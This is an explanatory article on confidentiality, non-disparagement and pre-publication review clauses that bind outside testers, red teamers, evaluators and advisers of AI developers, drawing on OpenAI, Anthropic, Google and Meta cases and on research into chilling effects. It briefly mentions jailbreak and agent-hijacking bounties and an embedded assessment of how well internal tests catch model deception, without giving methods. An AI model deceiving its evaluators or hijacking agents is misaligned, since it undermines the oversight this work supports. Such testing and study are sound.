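# Non-disclosure agreements, whistleblower protection and the freedom to criticise AI developers

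## Who tests and advises AI developers, and what they agree to

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind rely on people outside their staff to test their models and advise on how those models should behave. Some are academics who give a few hours a year. Others are employed by research organisations devoted almost entirely to this work, or are paid to rate chatbot answers. Here, "participant" means anyone outside a developer's permanent staff who tests its systems or advises it, paid or unpaid.

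Outside testers and advisers often work under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to share information it defines as confidential. An NDA lets a developer show them a model months before its public release. It also restricts what they can say afterwards, which matters most when they have found a problem.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, lists three reasons for a company to invite outsiders in. Outsiders can check whether the company's own safety tests support its conclusions, try methods it did not use, and provide expertise it lacks, for example on biological weapons.

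### How outsiders take part

In early-access testing, a developer lets selected people use a model before release. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, an announcement from December 2024, invited safety and security researchers to apply to test its next models. Sometimes the company chooses specialists itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of experts who worked through biological scenarios they had devised, using a version of the model that answers any request, however harmful. They then scored how much the model would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors and has them sign NDAs. Some early-access testers are unpaid, however, and artists who tried the company's video generator, Sora, complained about this in 2024.

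Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults, and a red-team network is a standing pool of people whom a developer can call on to do it. OpenAI recruited one in 2023 from fields including chemistry, child safety and linguistics, and did not require experience with AI. Members could give as little as five hours a year, testing a new model or one part of a model already in use, and OpenAI pays them for time spent on projects. They can publish their other research, but project work falls under an NDA and may stay confidential indefinitely. Recruitment closed in December 2023, though OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* still refers readers to the network's page. According to the same entry, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries worked on GPT-4o some months before its public launch.

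A bug bounty pays only those who find a qualifying flaw. Hunters mostly work on products already on sale, and in a public bounty they accept posted rules instead of negotiating a contract. OpenAI runs several bounties. In November 2026 it raised its top reward for security flaws to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A separate public bounty, opened in March, covers risks specific to AI, such as planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). It excludes jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its safeguards. OpenAI handles some jailbreaks through private campaigns such as the Bio Bounty Program, which it made permanent in July (OpenAI, 2026). Vetted applicants to that programme sign an NDA and compete for up to $50,000.

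A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that assesses a developer's models or safety claims. In a commissioned evaluation, it applies its own methods or reviews the developer's. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave evaluators early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards, and let several of them read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Evaluators sign NDAs, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI offers all of them payment or free use of its models, which some decline, and no payment depends on the result.

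In the newest arrangement of this kind, evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the nonprofit's terms in unusual detail. From early December, its staff have six weeks on site to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and similar behaviour. They can use at least one model that OpenAI keeps for internal use and read transcripts from earlier training runs. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI can ask for redactions before the report is published, and Transluce cannot publish anything about internal-only models.

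Expert councils advise on policy and product design, and their members may hear of plans without testing a model. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduces a group of psychologists, physicians and computing researchers, most with posts at universities or hospitals, who meet company staff regularly. The announcement doesn't state their pay or what they sign, but it makes clear that OpenAI still makes the decisions. According to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by The Decoder, the council unanimously opposed a planned "Adult Mode" for ChatGPT in January 2026, after the company had told members that it meant to go ahead. The public learned of the objection from that story. When a company rejects advice, an adviser's main leverage is to say so publicly, so a confidentiality clause may constrain a council member more than a bounty hunter.

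Public consultations ask much larger groups, often without special expertise, what they want from AI. OpenAI mentions "collective alignment projects", its name for gathering public views on model behaviour, but gives no terms for them. A person who only comments on published rules or sample answers learns few secrets, and needs to promise little beyond letting the company use the response. Public red-teaming events are similarly open, partly because they take place after a system is built. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, drew on 26 interviews and observation of three such events. It found that the public evaluates systems already built but has no direct hand in shaping those still in development.

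Outsourced rating work probably involves more people than the expert programmes, and it is the hardest to examine from outside. Raters compare, grade or write answers that developers use to train models. An outside vendor usually hires and pays them, so their confidentiality agreements may be with the vendor, and some never learn which developer they are working for. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an academic index of what AI companies disclose, records that OpenAI did not disclose its main sources of human-written training data or the instructions it gives them. Outsiders who don't know which vendors are involved can't ask them what raters sign.

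### Three clauses that do different things

People often call any restrictive contract an "NDA", so the term covers at least three separate promises. A participant may have made one without the others.

An NDA in the strict sense protects information, as in this invented example: "The Tester shall not disclose any output of an unreleased model." A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to say negative things about a company, even when they are true and public: "The Tester shall make no statement that could damage the Company's reputation." Pre-publication review gives the company a right to see, cut or approve a text before it is published: "The Tester shall publish nothing about the Services without the Company's written approval."

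Suppose a tester gets an unreleased chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose of medicine for a child. The first sentence bars her from describing the exchange, but she can still argue from public facts that the company launches products too quickly. The second bars her from making that argument, even after a newspaper has printed the exchange. The third lets the company read her article before it is published and, because it requires approval, block it by never replying, though it bans no particular fact or opinion.

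Real agreements mix these elements and vary in strength. Transluce let OpenAI request redactions but kept editorial control of its report. OpenAI has published excerpts from stricter contracts. One allows non-commercial academic publication only after OpenAI's written approval and treats an evaluator's own findings as OpenAI's confidential information if they came from a model not yet public. Another makes its own terms confidential too, so a participant would need permission to show them to a colleague.

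The excerpts contain no non-disparagement language. OpenAI presents them as illustrations, so its other contracts may contain some, and the exit agreements it once gave employees did include a non-disparagement clause. The excerpts do include an exception that lets the participant disclose what a law or court order requires, after trying to keep the disclosure narrow and letting OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

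### The case for confidentiality

Some of this secrecy has good grounds. The most familiar is protecting trade secrets, which are valuable because competitors do not have them and which their owners take steps to protect. Serious testing can require access to these secrets. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven security risks of outside access, including theft of the model, stolen login details, and access that continues after the work has ended. The paper, from the British defence institute RUSI, had Google's support and drew on 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. Its severity ratings are indicative judgements from workshops about what could go wrong, and they provide little evidence of how often evaluators have leaked anything.

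A leak about an unreleased product can mislead people as well as reveal a launch early. The GPT-4o testers worked with snapshots from different stages of training, some with less mature safeguards, so a fault one of them found in spring might have been gone by the release. A developer can fairly ask that nobody present such a fault as one in the finished product.

Some findings are dangerous in themselves. A prompt that reliably extracts help with a biological weapon is as useful to an attacker as to the engineer who has to block it, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that detailed documentation of safeguards can help people exploit them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI issued for outside assessors in September 2026 include time to make repairs before publication. This reason for confidentiality weakens as the repair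 proceeds, so a fixed delay works about as well as permanent silence, except where the details would still help someone attack another model.

Protecting personal data is the reason for confidentiality least tied to the company's own interests. Testers and raters may read conversations in which real users discuss their health or families. The duty to keep these conversations confidential protects the users and continues after the product launches.

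All four reasons concern particular information. They can justify withholding a method, a transcript or a date, sometimes for years, but it is hard to see how any of them justifies the ban on unfavourable opinion that a non-disparagement clause adds. Protecting information also doesn't always require broader limits on speech. Hurel and colleagues list technical and procedural safeguards alongside contractual ones, and a company that limits what an evaluator can copy, and for how long, has less need to restrict what the evaluator later writes.

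### How a participant's position differs from an employee's

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger, usually discovered through their work, to a person or body that might act on it. Retaliation is harm, such as dismissal, a lawsuit or loss of access, done to someone because they reported or criticised something. A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech because they fear a penalty or are unsure what the rules allow. It can affect many people who have never suffered retaliation themselves.

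Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI punished them for speaking out on safety or working with outside researchers, and the company's reply that they had mishandled sensitive information. If the company is right, the firings were not retaliation, but there could still be a chilling effect, because uncertainty about the rules could silence staff whichever account is true. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid and had to guess where the line was. All three have a stake in the dispute, and their account is weaker evidence than the colleagues' own testimony would be.

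Employees have a salary to lose, and often shares in the company, but most participants do not. A professor on an expert council who criticises the developer, for example, still has a university job. Raters are the exception, since a vendor can drop them as easily as an employer can drop an employee, and often more easily.

The law tends to protect employees better than outside testers and advisers. Legislators wrote many protections against retaliation with dismissal and demotion in mind, and although some extend to contractors, they may not cover an unpaid tester or a volunteer adviser. Retaliation against outside participants is also harder to prove. OpenAI told applicants to its red-team network that it would choose people for each project by "the right fit" and that nobody should expect to test every model. This is a sensible way to run a pool of specialists, but a member who publishes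 something critical and hears nothing more cannot tell whether they are being punished or were simply not selected.

An evaluation organisation's research depends on access, so future access can matter to it nearly as much as a salary does to an employee. Developers still grant most of that access at their own discretion. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports researchers' complaints that the November programme falls far short of that, and Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same criticism but welcomes the pilot as something "no one was forcing OpenAI to do". The three fired employees had feared that OpenAI would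 use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it did not, and METR is among the four assessors. Still, a company that can widen or narrow access at will has influence over its evaluators even if it never threatens them.

Transluce's pilot with OpenAI runs into January, and the two plan a broader assessment in early 2027, though its details remain open. Transluce will therefore probably be writing up its findings while it negotiates its next round of access. It has some protection because it takes no fee, will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and can take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It may also have some bargaining power, since the Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can do this work. An individual member of a red-team network, such as one chemist among a hundred testers, has much less bargaining power.

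## Reading an agreement for limits on criticism

Most testers and advisers have little power to change a developer's terms, but they can find out what those terms would stop them from saying. It helps to read the definition of confidential information first, because several later clauses depend on it. Statutes override some of the terms described below, but a reader has to know what a term forbids before asking whether a statute overrides it.

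### Eight clauses, in order

The definition of confidential information determines how much of a tester's experience the agreement covers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under NDA. "Findings" includes the tester's own conclusions. "Communications" presumably includes the company's emails, so a tester whose report OpenAI ignored could not tell anyone. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is similarly broad. Participants may disclose that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need Anthropic's express permission to disclose anything else about it, including matters the drafters did not foresee. A narrower definition covers what the company needs to protect, such as the design of its safeguards, and excludes public information, anything the tester already knew, and the tester's opinions.

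Lawyers call the exceptions written into these clauses carve-outs. The common one for disclosure "required by law" covers a tester who receives a court order but not one who decides to warn a regulator. Exceptions also differ in whom they let a person speak to. Permission to report to a government agency doesn't cover writing an article or briefing another research group. Some exceptions carry conditions, such as telling the company first. A better carve-out covers voluntary reports as well as compelled ones, doesn't require telling the company first, and names the people a worried tester would turn to, such as regulators, the police, a lawyer, and perhaps another developer whose model has the same fault.

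A confidentiality duty with no end date can outlast any reason for it. OpenAI warned its red-team network that projects might stay confidential indefinitely, so a fault found before launch could remain secret after the company had withdrawn the model. Anthropic's bounty terms keep jailbreaks confidential even after Anthropic has fixed them. The method may still work on another company's model, but that hardly justifies stopping a participant from mentioning that the jailbreak existed. An agreement can set time limits that match the reasons for secrecy. For example, it might let a tester disclose a finding on the day the model launches, or ninety days after reporting it, and still protect users' personal data permanently.

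It also matters who approves publication, on what grounds and by when. A right to approve with no deadline amounts to a veto. An agreement can protect most of the company's legitimate interests by giving it thirty days to identify confidential information, allowing no other objections, and treating silence as approval.

A developer can also let participants decide what to disclose. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives about 50 organisations access to its Mythos model so that they can find security holes in software. The original terms barred them from sharing their findings outside the programme. In May, Quartz (2026) reported, Anthropic let them share findings at their own discretion with regulators, open-source maintainers or the public, provided they allowed time for repairs and left out details that attackers could use. They could also disclose that they took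 part. The change came amid pressure from lawmakers, though Anthropic said that the partners had pushed for the secrecy, partly because they feared becoming targets. The new terms probably do more for security than for criticism of Anthropic, since most of the flaws the partners find are in other companies' software.

A non-disparagement clause may appear under another name, such as "publicity" or "professional conduct", so searching the whole text for words like "derogatory", "reputation" and "goodwill" can help to find it. The main question is whether a true statement can break the clause. Defamation law already covers damaging falsehoods, so a clause limited to false statements of fact adds little, but a ban on "disparaging" remarks can bar a fair review of a product on sale. Whom the clause protects also matters, because "the Company and its affiliates" may include investors and business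 partners the tester has never heard of. The obvious remedy is to delete the clause. If the company won't agree to that, a tester can ask for an end date and an exception for anything related to safety.

Some agreements are themselves secret, which misleads outsiders. When a well-known expert never criticises a company, people will reasonably assume that the expert has no criticism to make. A company may have grounds for hiding a fee it negotiated with one person, but it has a much weaker case for hiding the restrictions. A narrower clause would keep only the fee confidential.

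Clauses on feedback affect who can publish a finding. If a tester assigns ownership of her reports to the company, she may need permission to reprint her own words even after the secrets in them have become public. Anthropic's bounty terms don't take ownership, but they let the company use, share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them. Combined with the confidentiality terms, this lets Anthropic publish a participant's jailbreak when the participant can't, so the company chooses which findings the public hears about. A non-exclusive licence would give a developer everything it needs to fix its model, and would let the tester keep the copyright and publish once confidentiality ended.

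The last thing to check is the penalty for a breach. The agreement may make the tester liable for all the company's losses and its legal fees, or let the company take back what it paid. For an unpaid tester, the most likely penalty is loss of access. Many contracts send disputes to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court, so the public may never learn that the company accused anyone. A milder contract would cap damages at the tester's fee, let the tester correct a mistake before any penalty, and let the tester keep past payments.

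A company can also seek an order that stops a person from speaking. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an order Meta obtained against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director, after arguing that her memoir broke a non-disparagement agreement. She may not promote the book and had to retract disparaging comments, but her publisher can still advertise it. Her lawyers allege that Meta monitors her public appearances, including ones unrelated to the book.

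### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-documented restrictive agreement in the industry is one OpenAI gave to departing employees, not testers. It is still useful for practice because it contains nearly all of these clauses, and they reinforce one another.

The papers that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing employees began with a letter requiring anyone with vested equity to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep that equity. Equity vests once an employee has worked long enough to earn it, so OpenAI was asking people to sign in exchange for pay they thought they already owned. The release listed no other payment and lapsed if the employee did not sign within seven days.

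The agreement defined "proprietary information" to include OpenAI's policies, staffing, practices and even "philosophies". The employee could not disclose any of this, or "anything relating to it", at any time without written consent from the chief operating officer. A complaint that the company had put too few people on safety would arguably have disclosed its staffing. The exceptions let an employee obey a court order, exercise labour rights that no contract can waive, disclose sexual harassment, and give information to a government agency. An employee who went to an agency could not collect money from OpenAI as a result. No exception allowed a former employee to take a safety concern to a journalist, another researcher or the public.

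The employee also promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI, or about its officers, investors and lawyers. Since the list names defamation separately, "disparaging" presumably covered true statements too. The ban applied only to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", which might have helped a critic, since a sober paper on safety arguably has another purpose. But an employee with a fortune at stake would hardly want to test that reading before an arbitrator. The same paragraph forbade interference with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and prospective employees. Readers later disagreed about whether this barred only poaching them or also warning them in public.

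The employee had to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever", except from a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant or close relative, and was liable if any of those people talked. In a Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. The text protected the agreement's "terms" and not its existence, but it would be hard for former employees to explain that they were barred from criticising the company without revealing a term. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could claim all its damages, take back the equity and recover its legal costs. Disputes went to private arbitration in San Francisco.

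Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, left in April 2024 without signing. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so refusing left him free to give opinions and argue from public facts, but not to reveal what he had seen inside the company.

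Vox published the terms on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published incorporation documents from April 2023, which Business Insider reported carried Altman's signature. In the same article, Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

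Altman's statement that OpenAI never cancelled any equity may well be true, but the threat of cancellation could work without being carried out. OpenAI could also threaten to exclude former employees from the share sales it arranged, and shares in a private company are hard to sell any other way. It told at least one former employee who had not signed the agreement that he would be excluded.

According to NBC Los Angeles (2024), OpenAI confirmed in a 23 May memo to former staff that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. A spokesperson said OpenAI would drop the clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to disparage the employee. Senior employees are more likely to have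 the bargaining power to get one, so the exception may have left some of the best-informed critics bound.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees, which OpenAI confirmed. AIWI cites an estimate, posted on the forum LessWrong, that more than 500 people may have signed, and counts five who have publicly said that OpenAI released them. Neither figure is a good measure of how many people are still bound. The estimate came from a list of former staff, some of whom turned out never to have signed, and people who were free to speak had little reason to announce it. Some may also have doubted that they were allowed to, since a release from the non-disparagement clause did not necessarily lift the secrecy clause. At least one former employee asked OpenAI's permission before mentioning the release.

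### Similar clauses at other developers

In the June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked developers to give up such clauses. By July people were asking about Anthropic, and Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the company had put non-disparagement terms into its severance agreements by default, and into some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity, had begun removing them on 1 June, and would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was now free to say so, even if the agreement forbade it.

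In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, the AI researcher Neel Nanda published the wording of one of these agreements, which he signed when he left Anthropic in 2022 after six months there. Each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other. Because of the "or", a disparaging remark would break the agreement even if it was true. The exceptions allowed reports that British law protects, and reports of crimes or regulatory breaches to the authorities. Both sides had to keep the agreement's existence and the circumstances of his departure secret. The agreement refers to the person signing as "the Consultant", which suggests that such terms can apply to people who are not permanent employees.

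The pressure to sign was much milder than at OpenAI. Anthropic offered a cash payment, which Nanda could have turned down without losing anything already earned, and it paid for an independent lawyer. But the restriction on criticism was barely narrower than OpenAI's, and the secrecy clause went further because it explicitly covered the agreement's existence. Anthropic lifted both clauses when Nanda asked. Nanda then reported having nothing "too disparaging" to say, and regretted undervaluing the ability to speak freely.

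Google's clauses became public in November 2026. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind think the terms could silence warnings about AI. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a lifelong ban on criticism. Google says it does not enforce the ban against former staff and now gives recruits a different contract, but the researchers want it to amend the old agreements too. Their request is reasonable, because a company can start enforcing a clause again more easily than it can go back on a signed amendment. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Працівники Google кажуть, що їм заборонили розповідати правду про ШІ* (2026), summarising the Washington Post, adds that many signed as a condition of being hired. They could hardly have known then what they would later want to criticise.

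Some companies have gone further and published a general promise. The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, scores developers on whether they state explicitly that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot block whistleblowing about safety. In the January 2026 edition, as AIWI reports, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google each scored 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0. The scores reflect public statements, so a red teamer who works for a company that scored 10 should still check whether her contract contains the promise.

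### The Sora early-access programme

All of those clauses became known through a company's own staff. Disputes over outside participants' agreements rarely become public, but one did in November 2024, when about 300 artists had free access to Sora, OpenAI's then-unreleased video generator.

On 26 November some of them put a page online that let anybody use the tool. In an accompanying open letter, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues objected to testing a product unpaid for a company valued at $150 billion, and to needing the OpenAI team's approval for every output before sharing it. They thought the programme served "PR and advertisement" more than art or criticism. As Goldman (2024) points out in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, they had leaked access to Sora and not the model itself. OpenAI could therefore end the leak by switching off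 access. After about three hours it did so for every artist in the programme, including those who had taken no part in the protest.

OpenAI rejected the complaint. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), the company said that taking part was voluntary, that nobody had to provide feedback, and that artists only had to use the tool responsibly and keep details confidential during development.

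The two accounts could describe the same contract, even though they sound incompatible. If the agreement defined an unreleased model's videos as confidential, an artist who only had to protect "confidential details" would still have needed permission to share any clip. OpenAI's published excerpts treat evaluators' findings from unreleased models this way. Neither side quoted the Sora agreement, so this reading is a guess. Such a term would have seriously limited criticism, because an artist who thought the results clumsy could have said so but would have needed permission to share the clips as evidence.

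Participation was voluntary, which is a fair reply to the complaint about unpaid work. It is a weaker reply to the complaint about approval, because people who accept a confidentiality duty are normally still bound by it after they leave.

TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* reports that the artists accused OpenAI of forcing testers to share only positive feedback, but their letter doesn't make that allegation or give an example of a clip that OpenAI refused to clear. An approval rule can have the same effect if the company rejects unflattering work, but nobody has shown that OpenAI did. Artnet's *Artists With Early Access to A.I. Tool Release Blistering Open Letter* reports that the group declined to say whether they feared repercussions or whether OpenAI had any legal standing to stop them sharing what they made. The only penalty on record is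 the loss of access, which OpenAI described as a temporary pause.

### One clause and five sentences

Suppose a tester signs an agreement containing this invented clause: "The Tester shall not disclose any output of the Model, any result of testing it, or any other non-public information learned through the Programme, without the Company's written consent." The agreement has no non-disparagement clause and no end date. The model, Wren, is a legal research assistant that has since gone on sale. The company has announced that outsiders tested it, without naming them. The tester wants to publish five sentences.

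1. "Wren invented court rulings in 11 of the 40 questions I gave it." The clause forbids this, since the sentence reports both outputs and a test result. Because the duty has no end date, neither the launch nor a repair makes any difference.

2. "The company gave us nine days to test it." The clause forbids this too, unless the company has published the dates. Nine days is not much of a trade secret, but the figure is non-public and she learned it through the programme. For anyone deciding how far to trust the testing, it may be the most useful sentence of the five.

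3. "Wren is worse at legal research than its main rival." This depends on how she knows. If she is drawing on the programme, it is a test result and she can't publish it. If she buys an ordinary subscription after the launch, tests both products afresh and reports only what she finds then, the clause does not apply. She should keep records of the second test, because the company may suspect her of passing on the first.

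4. "The company releases products before it understands them." She can publish this as long as she argues from public facts, since the clause restricts information and not opinion. "Having tested Wren, I think the company releases products before it understands them" is riskier, because it hints at a result. A non-disparagement clause would probably have forbidden both versions.

5. "I signed a confidentiality agreement with the company." The clause probably allows this. It does not mention the agreement, and a contract she signed herself is hardly something she "learned through the Programme". But the company has not named its testers, and it could argue that her involvement is non-public information. She would do best to get a written answer before she signs.

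Two additions to the clause would let her publish the sentences that it now blocks or leaves in doubt. If the duty ended when Wren went on sale, she could then publish the fault and the comparison. If the clause also excluded the length and conditions of the test and the existence of the agreement, she could disclose those at any time. The company would still be able to keep Wren's behaviour secret until the launch.

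## How much people hold back beyond what the terms forbid

The tester in the Wren example is allowed to publish her opinion that the company releases products before it understands them, but it is harder to say whether she would. Apparently nobody has measured how often people who test or advise AI developers keep lawful criticism to themselves. Most measured effects come from studies of employees in other industries, nearly all of them American, and the evidence from AI consists of a few surveys and personal accounts. The older research shows fairly convincingly that contracts make people more cautious, but its percentages don't apply to testers and advisers.

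People keep quiet for different reasons, which need different remedies. They may fear a lawsuit, be unsure what the terms cover, or stand to lose money or future access. Some feel loyal to the company or want a reputation for discretion. A clearer clause helps a tester who is unsure what she may say, but not one who fears that the company won't invite her back.

### Employer reviews after three states narrowed NDAs

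The best evidence on NDAs themselves comes from three US states that stopped employers from using them to hide unlawful conduct at work. California's law took effect in January 2019, New Jersey's in March 2019 and Illinois's in January 2020. California's went furthest because it explicitly covered non-disparagement agreements and applied to contracts workers had already signed. New Jersey's covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment.

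Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied what happened next on Glassdoor, a website where current and former staff anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars. Their main analysis used about 3.65 million reviews from 2015 to mid-2021. They could not tell which reviewers had signed an NDA, so they used a survey of 33,000 workers to estimate how common NDAs were in each industry, from 41% of workers in construction to 70% in professional and technical services. They then compared how reviews changed after each law in industries with many NDAs and industries with few, and in states that had changed the law and states that had not. Comparing industries helps separate the effect of these laws from that of other measures against harassment, which the three states passed at about the same time.

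In an industry with average NDA use, the average rating fell by about 5%. One-star reviews became 16% more common and five-star reviews about 14% less common. Reviewers wrote about 8% more under "cons" and mentioned harassment or bullying 22% more often. They also became 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests they worried less about retaliation. The journal PNAS published a later version in 2026. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that version's results as a 6% fall in ratings and a 24% rise in mentions of harassment, with no change in the length of the "pros".

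Worsening workplaces seem unlikely to explain the lower ratings. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, an early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), finds that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited NDAs.

Much of the change in reviews probably reflects things the old contracts did forbid, so it isn't evidence of excess caution. Two results suggest that there was some excess caution as well. Ratings for career opportunities and senior management also fell, although the new laws gave nobody a right to complain about a dull job or a poor manager. Sockin and colleagues also found a similar, temporary fall in ratings after the Harvey Weinstein scandal, more than a year before any of the laws passed. No law had yet changed what the contracts could forbid, so at least some people had apparently been holding back things they could have said all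 along, or had become more willing to take a risk. The researchers attribute 20–30% of the later effects on ratings and on hidden details to news coverage of NDAs.

The study doesn't separate fear of a lawsuit from fear of other retaliation, because the laws reduced both. The effect could also be larger or smaller for AI testers. Glassdoor hides reviewers' names, and although more than 100 employers have sued to learn them, most have failed. A red teamer who publishes a finding that only twenty people know about is much easier to identify. But most outside testers don't depend on the developer for a salary.

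### Clauses that work without the law behind them

Research on noncompetes, which forbid workers to join or start a competing business, gives a cleaner test of excess caution. Some US states enforce noncompetes and others don't, so researchers can see whether the clause still affects what workers do where it has no legal force.

Noncompetes seem to affect what workers do even in states that don't enforce them. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used nationally representative data on 11,500 people in the US workforce. Those with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and were more likely to go to a non-competitor when they did, whether or not their state enforced the clause. This is a correlation, and people who sign noncompetes may differ from other workers in ways that also affect how often they move.

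People hold back partly because they don't know the law. Prescott and Starr's *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (2024) found that employees tend to believe that even clearly unenforceable noncompetes, including their own, are enforceable. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's research, about 75% of employees in states that enforce noncompetes believed they were enforceable, as did about 70% in states that don't.

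Prescott and Starr also told some employees what the law was. This changed the employees' beliefs and what they said they would do, but the clause remained a factor in whether they would take a new job. If the same holds for criticism, telling testers that a clause is void will help less than deleting it.

The study with subjects most like outside testers is a field experiment on freelancers with short contracts. Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, worked with two finance firms on about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters, randomly varying whether an offer contained a noncompete, how prominent it was and how long it lasted. Every contract included an NDA. Removing the noncompete increased movement between competing employers by 36–52%. The random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of cause than the survey. The researchers found no sign that removing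 the noncompete led workers to leak secrets, and could rule out even small effects.

Many of the freelancers seemed unaware of their noncompete until the firm wrote to them after the job had ended. A developer's closing email reminding testers of their "continuing obligations" might also do more to silence them than an agreement they skimmed months earlier. People who are reminded of a clause may overreact to it. Sockin and colleagues mention Pariss Athena, who spoke on a podcast about racism she had experienced at a large technology company. She had forgotten signing an NDA as an intern, and almost as soon as the episode came out, she asked the host to remove it because she feared legal action.

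All three studies of noncompetes isolate the effect of a clause, or of beliefs about it, better than the effect of any particular fear. They also measure job moves, which often come with a raise, whereas someone who criticises a company usually gets nothing for it.

Suppose a tester thinks that publishing a critical article carries a 2% chance of a $500,000 claim, which is an expected cost of $10,000. If the article would earn her nothing and she considered only her own finances, she would stay silent, even if publishing would help the public. The $10,000 figure probably understates her worry, since a $500,000 judgment could ruin her and she would have to pay a lawyer even if she won.

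If the real chance is one in a thousand, the expected cost is $500. Many people would accept that for something they cared about, but the tester has no good way to learn what the real chance is. The company could tell her by stating in writing what it will never sue over.

### Promises of protection

Promises to protect whistleblowers can discourage reporting if they name specific forms of retaliation. *Words To Assure Protection for Whistleblowers Can Evoke Fear* (Hellegaard, 2016) describes an experiment by the accounting researchers James Wainberg and Stephen Perreault, who asked people to imagine misconduct at an auditing firm with a whistleblower hotline. Participants were less likely to report it when the hotline's description promised protection from specific forms of retaliation. The American Accounting Association, whose journal published the experiment, quotes the researchers' explanation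 that the promises increased the "salience of such threats", meaning that they drew participants' attention to risks such as losing their jobs.

Wainberg and Perreault's result doesn't mean that protection itself deters people from reporting, because they varied how vividly a notice described the danger, not whether whistleblowers had protection. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020), which did vary protection in a laboratory experiment, found that it led to more reports of misbehaviour, as one would expect, but not to the predicted improvement in detecting or deterring misbehaviour.

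Both experiments concern reports of misconduct in artificial settings, so they are only rough guides to public criticism of an AI company. Still, a developer would probably do better to promise testers, in one sentence, that they may criticise it than to list everything it promises not to do to them. Wainberg and Perreault suggest that organisations describe their commitment to ethical behaviour instead of giving such a list.

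### Money and future access

A company can also discourage criticism by giving people a stake in its success, without restricting their speech. Stock options let employees buy shares at a fixed price, so they gain if the share price rises and lose if a scandal brings it down.

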